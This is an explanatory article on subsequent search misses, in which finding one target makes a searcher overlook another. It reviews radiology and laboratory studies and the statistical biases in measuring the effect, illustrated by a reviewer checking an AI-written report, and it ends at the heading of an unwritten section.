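# Subsequent search misses: overlooking further errors after finding a first one

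## What is a subsequent search miss?

A subsequent search miss occurs when a searcher overlooks one target because they have already found another. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when radiologists raised the concern that a reader who had spotted one abnormality on an X-ray was more likely to overlook a second. Psychologists later produced the effect in university students searching for letters on a screen, so it does not seem to be specific to medical images. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of the medical and psychological work, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) attribute up to a third of certain radiological reading errors to such misses.

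A reviewer is checking a 30-page report that an AI system wrote. On page 2 she flags a wrong date for the passage of a law. On page 19 she reads that a drug lowered mortality and doesn't notice that the figures two paragraphs earlier show a rise. She may have relaxed after finding the first error, or she might have missed the second one anyway. Finding the wrong date caused the miss only if she would have caught the reversed conclusion when reading the same report on the same afternoon without finding anything on page 2.

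### A claim about causes

A subsequent search miss is a failure to find a further target because the searcher has already found one. By definition, the searcher would not have missed the further target if they had not found the first.

Published definitions vary in how much they include. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991), an early radiological study, describes the effect as one in which "a second lesion remains undetected after detection of another lesion". Taken literally, this says only that a miss follows a find. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014) add the comparison needed for a causal claim, which is that searchers are less likely to find the second target than if it were the only one there.

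*A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) uses some arithmetic to show that the difference is larger than it looks. If a searcher finds target A 65% of the time when it appears alone and the easier target B 90% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect finding the other, then the searcher will find both in 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% of displays that contain both, only A in 6.5%, neither in 3.5%, and only B in 0.35 × 0.90 = 31.5%. In nearly a third of these displays, then, the searcher finds the easy target and misses the hard one, as the reviewer did, but by assumption none of those misses is a subsequent search miss. Anyone who searched old reports for serious errors missed by reviewers who had caught a trivial one would therefore find plenty of apparent examples even if the effect did not exist.

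Three other causes of missed targets need to be kept apart from this one.

- Some targets are simply hard to find, and the reviewer might have passed over the reversed conclusion in a report with no other error in it.
- People tire, so page 19 may get a worse reading than page 2 whatever page 2 contained.
- Searchers tend to miss kinds of target that they seldom meet, and a reviewer who has corrected hundreds of dates may hardly ever have come across a reversed conclusion.

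Chance can account for many misses. Becker and colleagues model it with a quitting threshold. The time needed to find a target varies from one search to the next, and the searcher misses the target whenever that time exceeds what they are willing to spend. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 22 people saw every display twice. They missed a target on both viewings in 17.8% of displays that paired a faint letter with a dark one, compared with 4.8% of displays with two dark letters. The researchers attribute the 4.8% to chance and take the 17.8% as a sign that searchers repeatedly miss some targets. Because all these displays held two targets, the figures alone cannot separate the effect of a letter's faintness from the effect of having found the darker letter.

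In document review, the effect of tiredness is especially easy to mistake for an effect of the first find, because people mostly read from front to back and so usually make the first find before the miss. Comparing the reviewer with someone who read a version with the correct date on page 2 controls for tiredness, because both reach page 19 after eighteen pages of work.

The definition also requires that the searcher *found* the first target. If a reviewer never notices the wrong date but still does worse on page 19 than she would have without it, that is a mere presence effect. This is a loss in detecting one target because another is present, whether or not the searcher found the other first. The usual radiological design cannot separate this effect from a subsequent search miss. Adamo and colleagues explain that researchers compared readers' performance on an image with and without an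 added lesion, regardless of which lesion a reader found first.

It is less clear how much material makes up one search. A person can take in a laboratory letter display within seconds, whereas the wrong date and the reversed conclusion are seventeen pages apart. Some evidence suggests that one search can cover more than a single image. Cain and colleagues cite a 1994 radiology study in which the effect appeared even though the abnormalities were on separate films, said to be from the same patient. They conclude that the effect seems to operate at the level of the clinical case. By analogy, a reviewer might treat a 30-page report as one search. She might also start afresh with each chapter, in which case finding the wrong date on page 2 should have little effect on whether she notices the reversed conclusion on page 19.

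### The terms of a search experiment

Researchers compare averages over many searches because they can't rerun the reviewer's search with the first error removed. They use a few terms to make these comparisons.

A *target* is the thing searched for: a lesion, a weapon in a bag, a letter T, an error in a document. Everything else in view is a *distractor*. In the task that Cain and colleagues used, each display initially held 25 items, each a pair of short bars at right angles. The bars formed a perfect T in the targets but not in the distractors. A third of the displays had no target, a third had one (*single-target trials*), and a third had two, one dark and one faint (*dual-target trials*). Participants had up to 15 seconds to click on a T or to press the space bar if they saw none, and nobody told them beforehand how many targets there were. This makes the task resemble professional searching,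 because a radiologist or a reviewer also doesn't know how many targets there are, and so doesn't know when to stop.

The *hit rate* is the share of the targets present that the searcher finds. If a participant meets 80 faint Ts and clicks on 60, her hit rate for faint Ts is 75%. A subsequent search miss shows up as a gap between two hit rates for the same kind of target, one from trials where it was alone and one from trials where the participant had already found something else. (Getting a fair comparison between the two is harder than it sounds, as the arithmetic above may suggest.)

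A *false alarm* is a report of a target where there is none, such as a click on a distractor or a reviewer's complaint about a correct date. Hit rates mean little without a count of false alarms, because a participant who clicked on everything would score 100%. Cain and colleagues excluded every trial with a false alarm and dropped three participants who made them on more than a quarter of trials. False alarms also help to show why hits have fallen. If hits fall while false alarms stay level, searchers have become worse at telling targets from everything else. If both fall, searchers have become more reluctant to report anything. According to Adamo and colleagues, radiologists have seen both patterns, the first mostly with older plain-film chest X-rays and the second more often with computed ones.

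All of this applies to documents too, but nobody knows how many errors an ordinary report contains, so nobody can work out a hit rate. Experimenters get round this by putting a *planted error* into the text on purpose. To test the case of the reviewer, they could prepare one version of the report with only the reversed conclusion and another with both the reversed conclusion and the wrong date, and give the two versions to different people. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers catch the reversed conclusion in the first version. In the second, 100 reviewers flag the date and 45 of them go on to catch the conclusion. This drop of 15 percentage points might be a subsequent search miss effect, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the reviewers who flagged the date are a selected group. They may well be the more careful readers, in which case the true loss would be larger than 15 points.

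### Salience and severity

The wrong date is easier to notice than the reversed conclusion, and it does less harm if it stays in. *Salience* is how easily a searcher notices a target, and *severity* is how much harm an error does if the reviewer misses it. The two are independent, so an error can have any combination of them.

| | Does little harm | Does great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to notice** | A typo in a heading | A contradiction in the abstract |
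| **Hard to notice** | A wrong sign in a minor term of an equation | A false premise on which the argument rests |

The worry about long documents concerns one case in this table, where a reviewer finds the typo and then misses the false premise. The same effect with other pairs of errors would be much less troubling. If she finds the contradiction in the abstract and then overlooks a wrong sign in a minor term, she has still caught the more important error. And if the first error she finds is serious enough to reject the report, she may reasonably send it back without looking further. Any errors she then misses result from a decision about how to spend her time more than from a failure of search.

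Laboratory experiments mostly vary only salience. In the displays of Cain and colleagues, the salient Ts were 57% to 65% black and the others 22% to 45%, but no T was more serious to miss than any other. Such results are relevant to the rows of the table but not the columns. Medical images vary in both dimensions, but the literature does not always keep them separate. Adamo and colleagues introduce a study of patients with several injuries as a comparison of obvious and subtle fractures, then give the result for "major" and "minor" ones, as though these were the same distinction. The two may often coincide, but a fracture can be both dangerous and hard to see, so the distinction matters for patients.

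Searchers tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the effect should fall mainly on the less salient one. The harm therefore depends on which errors are less salient in a given kind of document. It is small if they are mostly wrong signs in minor terms, but the same loss in hit rate does much more harm if fluent prose hides a false premise and the only visible errors are typos and wrong dates. Experiments with grey letters can't show which of these cases describes AI-written reports.

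### How the effect got its names

W. J. Tuddenham wrote about the problem in a 1962 paper on visual search and reader error in X-ray diagnosis, and M. J. Smith discussed it in a 1967 book, *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. The older name, *satisfaction of search*, comes from this period, but later authors disagree about whom to credit. Adamo and colleagues name Smith, while Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2012), in *Self-Induced attentional blink*, cite Tuddenham. According to *Grabbing Your Attention* (Adamo, 2016), the phrase reflected the belief among researchers of the 1960s that a reader who had found one abnormality became "satisfied" with the meaning of the image and stopped before looking at all of it.

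This was a conjecture, and nobody tested it for more than twenty years. In the abstract of *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon had still not been studied in the experimental laboratory. Psychologists at first kept the old name, "satisfaction of search". Fleck, Samei and Mitroff used it in *Generalized “satisfaction of search”* (2010) for ten experiments with untrained searchers and no medical images. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff were still using it in August 2012, but when they published their findings in *Psychological Science* in 2013, as *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, they wrote of "subsequent search misses" instead.

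Cain and colleagues objected to the old name, "satisfaction of search", because it presupposes an explanation. It implies that a searcher misses the second target because she is satisfied with finding the first. By 2013, evidence that searchers usually keep looking after a first find had cast doubt on this explanation, and there were several rival ones. Cain and colleagues therefore recommended "subsequent search misses" as "more theory-neutral", and Becker and colleagues call it "mechanism-agnostic". The new term leaves open whether satisfaction causes the misses.

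Researchers still consider it possible that searchers stop too early because the first find seems to be enough, a hypothesis now called the *satisfaction account*. Radiologists mostly still use the older term, "satisfaction of search", for the effect itself, and even psychologists still use it to explain the newer term, as Adamo and Schmidt (2024) do in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*.

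## How was the effect found in X-ray reading and in the laboratory?

A fair test of whether finding one abnormality makes a radiologist miss another needs the same film with and without the first abnormality. Researchers can't instead compare different patients from a hospital's archive, because patients with two abnormalities tend to be sicker than patients with one, and their films may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to the first abnormality. No patient can supply both films, so Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues at the University of Iowa made the pairs artificially. Much of the radiological evidence since 1990 comes from their group.

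### Chest films with and without a nodule

Their first experiment, *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, set the pattern for most of the later ones.

1. The researchers took chest films, some of which already showed an abnormality, which they called the native lesion.
2. They made a second version of each film by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot in the lung of the kind that can turn out to be cancer. The nodule never overlapped the native lesion, which stayed physically identical.
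3. Radiologists read both versions and rated how confident they were in what they reported.
4. The researchers scored only the responses about the native lesion and compared the two versions.

If radiologists detect the native lesion less well on the second version, the nodule must be the reason, because nothing else on the film has changed. According to Adamo and colleagues, the researchers chose nodules because they were among the few abnormalities that could be simulated realistically on an X-ray. Some of the simulated nodules may have had sharper edges than real ones, making them easier to see. This did not bias the comparison, since the nodules were not scored, but it means that the experiments mostly concern what happens after a fairly easy first find.

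The confidence ratings let researchers distinguish poorer detection from reluctance to report. They use the ratings to draw a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each level of caution. Lusted introduced the method to radiology in 1971, as *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task* recounts, and radiologists have since used almost no other method to compare their performance under different conditions.

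Suppose a radiologist reads 50 films with a native lesion and 50 without. Counting only the reports she is nearly sure of, she finds 20 of the lesions (40%) and raises one false alarm (2%). Counting her moderately confident reports as well, she finds 30 (60%) and raises five false alarms (10%). Counting every hunch, she finds 38 (76%) and raises 15 (30%). These three points lie on one curve because her ability to detect lesions is the same at each, and only the confidence required to count a report differs. If she becomes more cautious, she moves down the curve, perhaps from 60% and 10% to 40% and 2%. If she becomes worse at telling lesions from normal anatomy, the whole curve drops, and at a false alarm rate of 10% she might find only 50% of the lesions.

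The method works only with cases of borderline difficulty, because everyone gives an obvious lesion the top rating, which reveals nothing about the shape of the curve. The films in these experiments are therefore harder to judge than many that a radiologist sees in a working day, so the hit rates don't show how often radiologists miss lesions in a clinic.

In the 1990 experiment, accuracy on the native lesions fell when the films contained nodules. The researchers summarised each radiologist's curve in two ways and found a loss on both measures (p = 0.025 and p = 0.017). When they pooled the ratings into a single curve, one measure showed a loss at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.047) and the other did not (p = 0.080). The p-values are consistent with one-sided tests on eight readers. Such tests count only a loss as evidence, which is reasonable when the hypothesis predicts one, but they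 also halve the p-value. On two-sided tests, neither pooled result would have reached the threshold. The researchers called the effect "substantial", but the evidence in 1990 was fairly thin and needed replication.

Later chest experiments did find the effect again. One was *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, although the researchers interrupted the radiologists to measure the effect, and the interruptions themselves lowered accuracy. Berbaum, in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, also reported fewer correct detections of native lesions on films with nodules. Berbaum (2000), in *Proper ROC analysis and joint ROC analysis of the satisfaction of search*, found a drop in accuracy too, and added a method that takes account of where on the film the radiologist locates the abnormality. Without the location, a radiologist who calls a film abnormal because of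 the wrong shadow can get credit for a hit.

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers read 58 chest films twice, once with a nodule and once without, while describing aloud what they were attending to. According to Adamo and colleagues, the effect was smaller under these conditions, possibly because talking made the radiologists search more deliberately.

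### Poorer detection or greater reluctance

Over the next fifteen years, digital images replaced film, and radiologists came to rely more on CT and MRI scans. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the nodule experiment with 64 digital chest images. Half already showed an abnormality, such as pneumonia, a broken rib or a collapsed lung. Twenty radiologists read every image twice, once with an added nodule and once without.

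The researchers also reanalysed the film experiments of 1990 and 2000 with the same modern techniques. The figures below include every report the radiologists made, however tentative, except false alarms about nodules.

| | Native abnormalities reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Film, no nodule** | 59.7% | 32.8% |
| **Film, nodule added** | 51.9% | 24.7% |
| **Digital, no nodule** | 46.7% | 17.4% |
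| **Digital, nodule added** | 39.5% | 11.6% |

In both periods, adding the nodule lowered the radiologists' hit rate by seven or eight percentage points and also reduced their false alarms. On the digital images, greater caution accounts for the whole loss, because the radiologists moved to a lower point on the same ROC curve. When the researchers held the false alarm rate at 10%, the hit rate was 32.9% without a nodule and 32.6% with one (P = .93).

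On film, caution explains only part of the loss, because the radiologists also became worse at detecting abnormalities. Among the reports they were most confident in, hits fell from 44.3% to 38.9% when a nodule was present, while false alarms went from 4.3% to 5.3%, a change well within chance. If the radiologists had only become more cautious, these false alarms would have fallen too.

This reanalysis complicates the contrast Adamo and colleagues draw between film studies, where usually only hits fell (Type I errors), and later digital studies, where false alarms more often fell too (Type II). Their contrast suggests that one phenomenon replaced another, but the 2015 figures suggest that the reluctance was there from the start and that the loss of accuracy later disappeared. More importantly, in both accounts detection itself got worse on film but not measurably on digital images.

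Why it stopped suffering is unclear. Berbaum and colleagues wonder whether radiologists' training and practice have changed. But the 2015 experiment used different images as well as different readers from the earlier ones, so either could be responsible. The radiologists did not spend less time on images with nodules, so haste does not explain their reluctance. The reluctance seems robust. In a later experiment of the same size, radiologists worked through a spoken checklist as they read, and the nodule again made them markedly less willing to report anything else.

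Whether a radiologist failed to notice a lesion or noticed it and did not report it makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for preventing such misses. More searching helps in the first case, while the second calls for a different standard for what to report. Reluctance to report also reduces false alarms, which lead to needless tests, whereas poorer detection has no such benefit. Similarly, a document reviewer might flag a wrong date and then let several doubtful passages go, some of them wrong and some fine. Counting only the serious errors she missed would make her seem less perceptive when she had only become less willing to flag doubtful passages.

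### Patients with several injuries

Unlike a simulated nodule added to a single chest film, an accident victim's injuries may be spread over many images. To study this situation, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994), in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, built 65 simulated patients by combining radiographs of several real people, chosen to look as if they came from one person. In 46 of the sets, one radiograph showed a subtle fracture. The researchers then made a second version of each set in which a previously normal radiograph showed another fracture.

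Radiologists detected the subtle fracture less accurately in cases where they had reported the other fracture. Unlike the chest results, this finding concerns a first target that the radiologist had reported.

The follow-up studies tested whether the seriousness of the first injury matters. They used much the same design, with an injury on the first images in one condition and none in the other, and measured how well people detected a subtle fracture later in the series. Berbaum (2001), in *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries*, found a loss after major first fractures and none after minor ones. Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (2007), in *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*, found the reverse. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures*, and Schartz, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma in CT*, also ran experiments,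 but only with serious first injuries.

| Study | First injury | Who read the images | Detection of the later or lesser fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berbaum, 2001 | Minor | 10 radiologists | No loss shown |
| Berbaum, 2001 | Major | 10 radiologists | Worse |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2007 | Minor | 12 radiology readers | Worse (P < .01) |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2007 | Major | 12 other radiology readers | No loss shown |
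| Berbaum and colleagues, 2007 | Major | 17 orthopaedic readers | No loss shown |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2012 | Major | 24 readers | No loss shown |
| Schartz and colleagues, 2016 | Severe | 20 radiologists | No clear loss (P = .07) |

The 2001 experiments used only ten simulated patients each, compared with 70 in 2007 and 2012, so the later results deserve more weight. In the 2007 study, the major injuries usually appeared on CT scans and the subtle fractures on ordinary radiographs, which is a weakness because the effect may not carry over from one kind of image to another. The 2012 experiment addressed this by showing the major injuries on radiographs too, and there was still no loss.

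Schartz and colleagues then put both injuries in a single CT examination of the neck. They matched 35 cases of severe neck injury with 35 similar cases without injury, and used software to add the same minor fracture to both members of 16 of the pairs. Radiologists were somewhat worse at finding the added fracture when a severe injury was present, but not by enough to rule out chance. With only 16 added fractures, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers noted that the loss was no greater than others had seen after less severe injuries, and concluded that the severity of the first injury does not determine whether a radiologist finds the second.

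That conclusion may be right, but the experiments do not establish it. A significant loss after minor injuries and a non-significant one after major injuries do not show that the two losses differ significantly, especially when different people read the two sets of images. The larger experiments support the narrower claim that a minor first injury can make radiologists miss a subtle fracture, while a major one has not reliably done so. This is a concern for document review, where the first error a person flags is often trivial. But the experiments do not quite match the case of the typo and the false premise, because the researchers chose the later fractures for being hard to see, and these were not necessarily more dangerous than the first injury.

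The abdominal studies are harder to interpret. In a contrast examination, the patient receives a substance that makes some organs stand out on the X-ray. In *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues started from the observation that radiologists report abnormalities outside the intestine less often when they perform such examinations, even abnormalities that are visible on a plain film. Radiologists have treated this as the same effect. But contrast changes the whole picture, while an added nodule changes one spot, and the bright areas might draw attention away from the rest even if the radiologist found nothing in them. These studies show that one part of an image can distract from another, but they are weak evidence that *finding* something does so.

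### What medical records can show

All the evidence above comes from experiments in which the researchers knew what each image contained. These experiments don't show how many errors the effect causes in ordinary practice. Neither does the estimate of up to a third that Adamo and colleagues take from Anbari and West, because someone reviewing old cases can't tell whether the radiologist would have caught the second abnormality if the first had not been there.

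Records of accident victims have the same weakness. Radiology Business reported that Banaste and colleagues found that the number of injuries, the number of body parts affected and the overall severity of the injuries predicted whether a radiologist had missed something. The team thought satisfaction of search was the likely reason. But if a radiologist had a 10% chance of missing each injury, regardless of what else he had found, he would miss at least one in 10% of patients with one injury and in 41% of patients with five. The number of injuries would then predict misses even though finding one injury never caused him to miss another.

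Clinical trials of cancer drugs have much larger sets of records, because sponsors often have a central group of radiologists review the scans from every hospital. *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging* (Sharma, Kota and colleagues, 2022) examined four such trials, which assessed 1,655 patients at a total of 8,036 timepoints. The radiologists followed RECIST 1.1, a standard set of rules for judging whether tumours have grown or spread. Once they had recorded that a patient's disease had progressed, they tended not to mark additional new lesions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this reflects satisfaction of search rather than incompetence.

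A simpler explanation is that progression is usually the critical endpoint in these trials, so once a radiologist has recorded it, marking a further lesion may change nothing. A radiologist who leaves one out could have seen it, or could have stopped looking because there was no reason to continue. Patients whose cancer is spreading also have more new lesions to miss. The large number of assessments does not resolve these problems, because none of them shows the same scan without the finding that established progression. The study is better evidence of how people behave when the rules of a task make one find sufficient.

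### Letters on a screen and weapons in bags

The radiological experiments did not show whether the effect was related to X-rays or to the training of the people who read them. In 2010, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff ran a study without either, in which untrained people searched for dark and faint Ts among shapes resembling an L.

The participants clicked on targets without rating their confidence, so the researchers compared hit rates instead of ROC curves. Participants found a faint T less often when they had also found a dark one than when the faint T appeared alone.

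Adamo and colleagues recount that the same set of experiments also produced the effect when both Ts were faint. The two targets therefore do not have to look different, and finding a faint target first can also make a searcher miss the second.

The effect appeared in only some of the ten experiments. It depended on how common each kind of target was, on the time limits and rewards given to the student participants, and on how many targets they expected. It tended to arise when participants had come to think of faint targets as unlikely and were under pressure to be efficient. Similar conditions occur outside the laboratory, for example when a reviewer who seldom sees a reversed conclusion is working to a deadline.

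In the laboratory studies, unlike the chest experiments, each click records which target the participant found and when. Researchers can therefore restrict the comparison to displays in which the participant found the easy target first, and later studies did. But Fleck and colleagues did not use matched pairs, as the chest experiments had. They placed the letters at random, so the arrangement differed between displays with one target and those with two. This random placement, together with the selection of trials by which target participants found first, later turned out to exaggerate the size of the effect.

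Letters are also poor stand-ins for real targets because there are so few kinds of them. Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search X-rayed bags for forbidden objects, offers much more variety. Adamo and colleagues describe two studies of this kind of simulated baggage search, one by Mitroff and colleagues and one by Biggs and colleagues. The second used nearly 100 possible targets and sorted pairs of them by whether the two objects were identical, whether they had the same colour, and whether they belonged to the same category, as a gun and its bullets do.

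The effect appeared in every comparison, but its size varied. Searchers missed the second object more often when it was unlike the first, and they did best when the two were identical. Even then the effect remained, and a player who had just found a pistol was more likely to overlook a second pistol of exactly the same kind. The studies extend the effect to a large range of recognisable objects, but playing a game is not the same as screening luggage for a living. A player who misses a weapon loses only points, and one who finds the task dull can stop.

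## How large is the effect when it is measured correctly?

Most laboratory estimates of the effect are probably too high, because the usual calculation shows a loss even when finding one target has no influence on finding another. Correcting for this reduces the loss on the harder target from 19 percentage points to roughly 11 in one data set, and eliminates the loss in two others.

### Why the usual calculation exaggerates

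The most widely used measure compares how often searchers find a hard target, A, when it is alone with how often they find it when the display also holds an easier target, B. It counts only the two-target displays in which the searcher found B first. This restriction seems sensible, since a subsequent search miss can only happen after the searcher has found a target. This measure was one of several that *Getting satisfied with “satisfaction of search”* (Biggs, 2017) considered.

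In the earlier example from Becker and colleagues, searchers find A 65% of the time and B 90% of the time, independently of each other. If they find B first in four out of five displays where they find both, 1,000 displays with both targets would give the following results.

| What the searcher finds | Displays | How the usual calculation treats them |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 468 | Counts them as hits for A |
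| Only B | 315 | Counts them as misses of A |
| A, then B | 117 | Leaves them out |
| Only A | 65 | Leaves them out |
| Neither | 35 | Leaves them out |

The hit rate for A after B is 468 / (468 + 315), or about 60%. The rate for A alone is 65%, so finding B appears to lower the rate by five percentage points, although by assumption it has no effect. The calculation leaves out 182 displays in which the searcher found A and only 35 in which she missed it. No comparable displays are left out of the single-target rate, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

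The bias comes entirely from requiring that the searcher find B first. If the calculation kept every display in which the searcher found B, whether first or second, the hit rate for A would be 585 out of 900, or 65%. Fleck and colleagues calculated the effect that way in 2010, according to a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues. Psychologists added the requirement that B come first a few years later, because they wanted to measure how finding a target affects the search that follows.

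The size of the bias depends mainly on how often searchers find the hard target, B, first. If they always do, there is no bias. If they find B first in only half of the trials where they find both targets, the spurious loss in the example grows from 5 points to 17.

### Matching the displays

Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors*, pointed out the bias and tried to remove it through the design of the experiment. They made displays in sets of three. One display held two Ts, and the other two were copies of it, each with a different T replaced by a distractor. Every other item kept its position, shade and rotation. (The radiological experiments matched their images in much the same way, but usually had no version with only the added nodule.)

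Sixty students each searched 99 of these triplets. The members of each triplet appeared in different parts of the session so that students would be less likely to recognise them. For half of the students, each pair consisted of a dark T and a faint one, while for the rest all the letters were black.

The results confirmed that people tend to find the easier target first. When students found a particular T first in a pair, they were also more likely to find it in the copy where it stood alone, and they found it faster. This held even among the faint Ts, so shade was not the only thing that made a T easy to find.

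The researchers then limited the baseline to the faint Ts that students had not found first. Students found these same Ts 62.2% of the time when they appeared alone, compared with 64.3% for all the faint Ts. After finding the dark T first, students found the faint one 45.3% of the time, so the loss shrank from 19.0 points to 16.9. With black Ts, it shrank from 24.4 points to 22.0. The remaining effect appeared in 28 of the 30 students in the first group and all 30 in the second.

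Matching in this way corrects for much less of the bias than it seems to. It assumes that a T that is easy to find in a given arrangement of letters will be easy to find there every time. Becker and colleagues tested this assumption with the same data. If the arrangement determined which T was easier, students should have found the faint T first in the same arrangements in which they found it faster than the dark T when each was the only T. Each result occurred in about 29% of arrangements, but both occurred in only 12%. The overlap would be about 8% if the two results were unrelated and 29% if they always occurred together.

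Which target is easier to find therefore seems to change a good deal from one viewing to the next. Becker and colleagues suggest that preceding trials or a momentary drop in vigilance might be responsible. Copying the display can't reproduce either.

### Calculating what to expect without an effect

Becker and colleagues leave the biased measure as it is and work out what it would show if finding B made no difference. Only a shortfall from that expected rate then counts as evidence of an effect. The formula is:

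Expected rate = [P(A) × P(B) × P(A after B)] / [P(A) × P(B) × P(A after B) + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

- P(A) is the searcher's hit rate for A in single-target displays, and 1 − P(A) is the rate at which she misses it.
- P(B) is her hit rate for B in single-target displays.
- P(A after B) is a proportion of the dual-target displays in which she found both targets, namely those in which she found B first and A second.

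The numerator is the expected share of displays in which the searcher finds B and then A. The denominator is that share plus the share in which she finds only B. In the example, the numerator is 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.468 and the share with only B found is 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315, so the result is 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.315), or about 60% again. A searcher who finds A 60% of the time after finding B therefore shows no effect. If she finds it 50% of the time, the loss is 10 points, whereas the usual calculation would give 15. P(B) appears in every term and cancels out, so how easy B is to find matters only because it influences the order in which she finds A and B.

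One problem is that P(A after B) comes from the same dual-target displays whose result the formula is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore offer another way to estimate it, using only the times searchers took to find each target when it appeared alone. They pair every time for A with every time for B and count the pairs in which A took longer. The two estimates gave similar results, and the researchers consider the simpler one, from dual-target displays, acceptable when search times were not recorded.

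### One data set, four answers

In their review, Adamo and colleagues list four calculations from the experiment with dark and faint Ts. They express the effect as Cohen's d, which here is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses across searchers. A d of 1 means the average loss is as large as the typical spread between searchers.

| Displays with two Ts that count | Compared with | Cohen's d | Loss in percentage points |
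|---|---|---|---|
| Dark T found, in either order | All faint Ts alone | 0.93 | Not given |
| Dark T found first | All faint Ts alone | 1.63 | 19.0 |
| Dark T found first | The same faint Ts alone, in matched displays | 1.50 | 16.9 |
| Dark T found first | The expected rate | 0.95 | Not given |

The group averages give a rough figure for the last row. The students found 64.3% of faint Ts that appeared alone, and when they found both Ts, they found the dark one first about 72% of the time. From these values, the formula gives an expected rate of 56%. The actual rate was 45.3%, about 11 points lower. The figure is rough because Becker and colleagues apply the formula to each searcher separately. When they estimated the order from search times, d was slightly lower, at 0.79.

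The oldest calculation, in the first row, gives almost the same result as the newest. This fits the example above, in which a calculation that ignores the order of finding is unbiased.

Nobody seems to have corrected the figure for two black Ts in this way, but similar arithmetic is possible. If students found each T independently 79.1% of the time, they would find both in 62.5% of displays and at least one in 95.6%, so they would find a second T in 65.4% of the displays where they had found a first. They actually did so in 54.7%. The loss is again about 11 points, less than half of the 24.4 from the usual calculation. The real effect therefore looks substantial in both halves of the experiment, but considerably smaller than either the usual calculation or the matched displays suggest.

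### Where the effect disappeared

Becker and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with 26 and 33 students searching for a T and an O among Qs and misshapen Ls. By the usual calculation, both experiments showed a significant effect for both letters, with d as high as 0.82. When performance was compared with the expected rate, none of the four losses was significant. Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, favoured no effect by between 4.5 and 7.4 to one. When the researchers counted every find, regardless of order, students found each letter about as often in a pair as alone.

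Two differences from the experiment with dark and faint Ts may help to explain this. The researchers had not made one letter much more conspicuous than the other, so the order in which students found them probably varied a lot, which is when the bias is greatest. The students could also search for as long as they liked, whereas participants in the other experiment had 15 seconds. The null result is good evidence that the usual calculation can produce a significant effect when there is none. It doesn't show that most published effects arose this way, and Becker and colleagues explicitly warn against that conclusion. They can't correct most earlier studies because those papers report neither the order in which people found the targets nor the full search times.

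The two groups of researchers disagree about what can still be learned from the older work. Adamo and colleagues expected differences between conditions to be broadly right even if every estimate was too high, since the bias should affect all conditions equally. Becker and colleagues reply, apparently correctly, that this is true only if the conditions have the same hit rates and the same order of finding. Suppose two groups of participants both find A 65% of the time, and finding B does not impair their search for A. If one group finds B first in 95% of double finds and the other in 75%, the usual calculation gives a loss of 1 point in the first group and 7 in the second. A researcher could easily mistake this for a real difference in how prone the two groups are to subsequent search misses.

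The choice of measure can also determine whether two groups differ. In *Great expectations*, two groups of searchers found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of dual-target displays, but differed significantly on measures of subsequent search misses. Those measures also depend on how often each group finds the target in single-target displays.

The early chest X-ray results mostly avoid the problem because the researchers scored every native lesion, whether or not the radiologist had noticed the nodule. The result of the 1994 study of patients with several fractures is less certain. Becker and colleagues quote its report that the effect was not significant across all cases. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 85% of cases in which the radiologist had reported the added fracture.

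The arithmetic of Becker and colleagues doesn't support their suspicion that the same bias is present here. In the example, leaving out the displays in which a searcher missed B changes nothing as long as the order of finding isn't considered, and Adamo and colleagues list the 1994 study among those that did not take order into account. Still, a result that appears in only part of the data deserves less confidence than one that appears in all of it.

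### Careful and careless searchers

Differences between people can bias the result in the opposite direction and hide a real effect. Suppose that 100 careful reviewers each have an 80% chance of finding any given error, and 100 careless ones have a 20% chance. Overall, they find half of the errors. A first error is found by 80 of the careful reviewers and 20 of the careless ones. If finding it has no effect on their later search, 64 of those careful reviewers and 4 of those careless ones also find a second error. That is 68%, well above the overall rate of 50%, because most of the people who found the first error were careful.

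Suppose next that finding the first error lowers everyone's chance of finding the second by 10 percentage points. The careful reviewers now find the second error 70% of the time and the careless ones 10% of the time, so 56 and 2 of them succeed, and the hit rate is 58%, still above 50%. Anyone who compared these two figures would conclude that finding one error helps people find the next, even though it made every reviewer worse at finding it.

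Becker and colleagues advise calculating the effect separately for each person. Each searcher is then compared only with herself, so it no longer matters that careful people are more likely to make a first find. But this method requires many searches per person. Students can search hundreds of letter displays in a session, whereas a reviewer who reads one long report supplies only one observation.

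Even separate calculations don't fully remove the problem, because one person may be careful at some times and careless at others. A searcher who is alert on half of her trials and distracted on the rest could alone produce exactly the figures above. Her finds would cluster in the alert trials, which would hide some or all of the harm that a first find does.

### The mere presence effect

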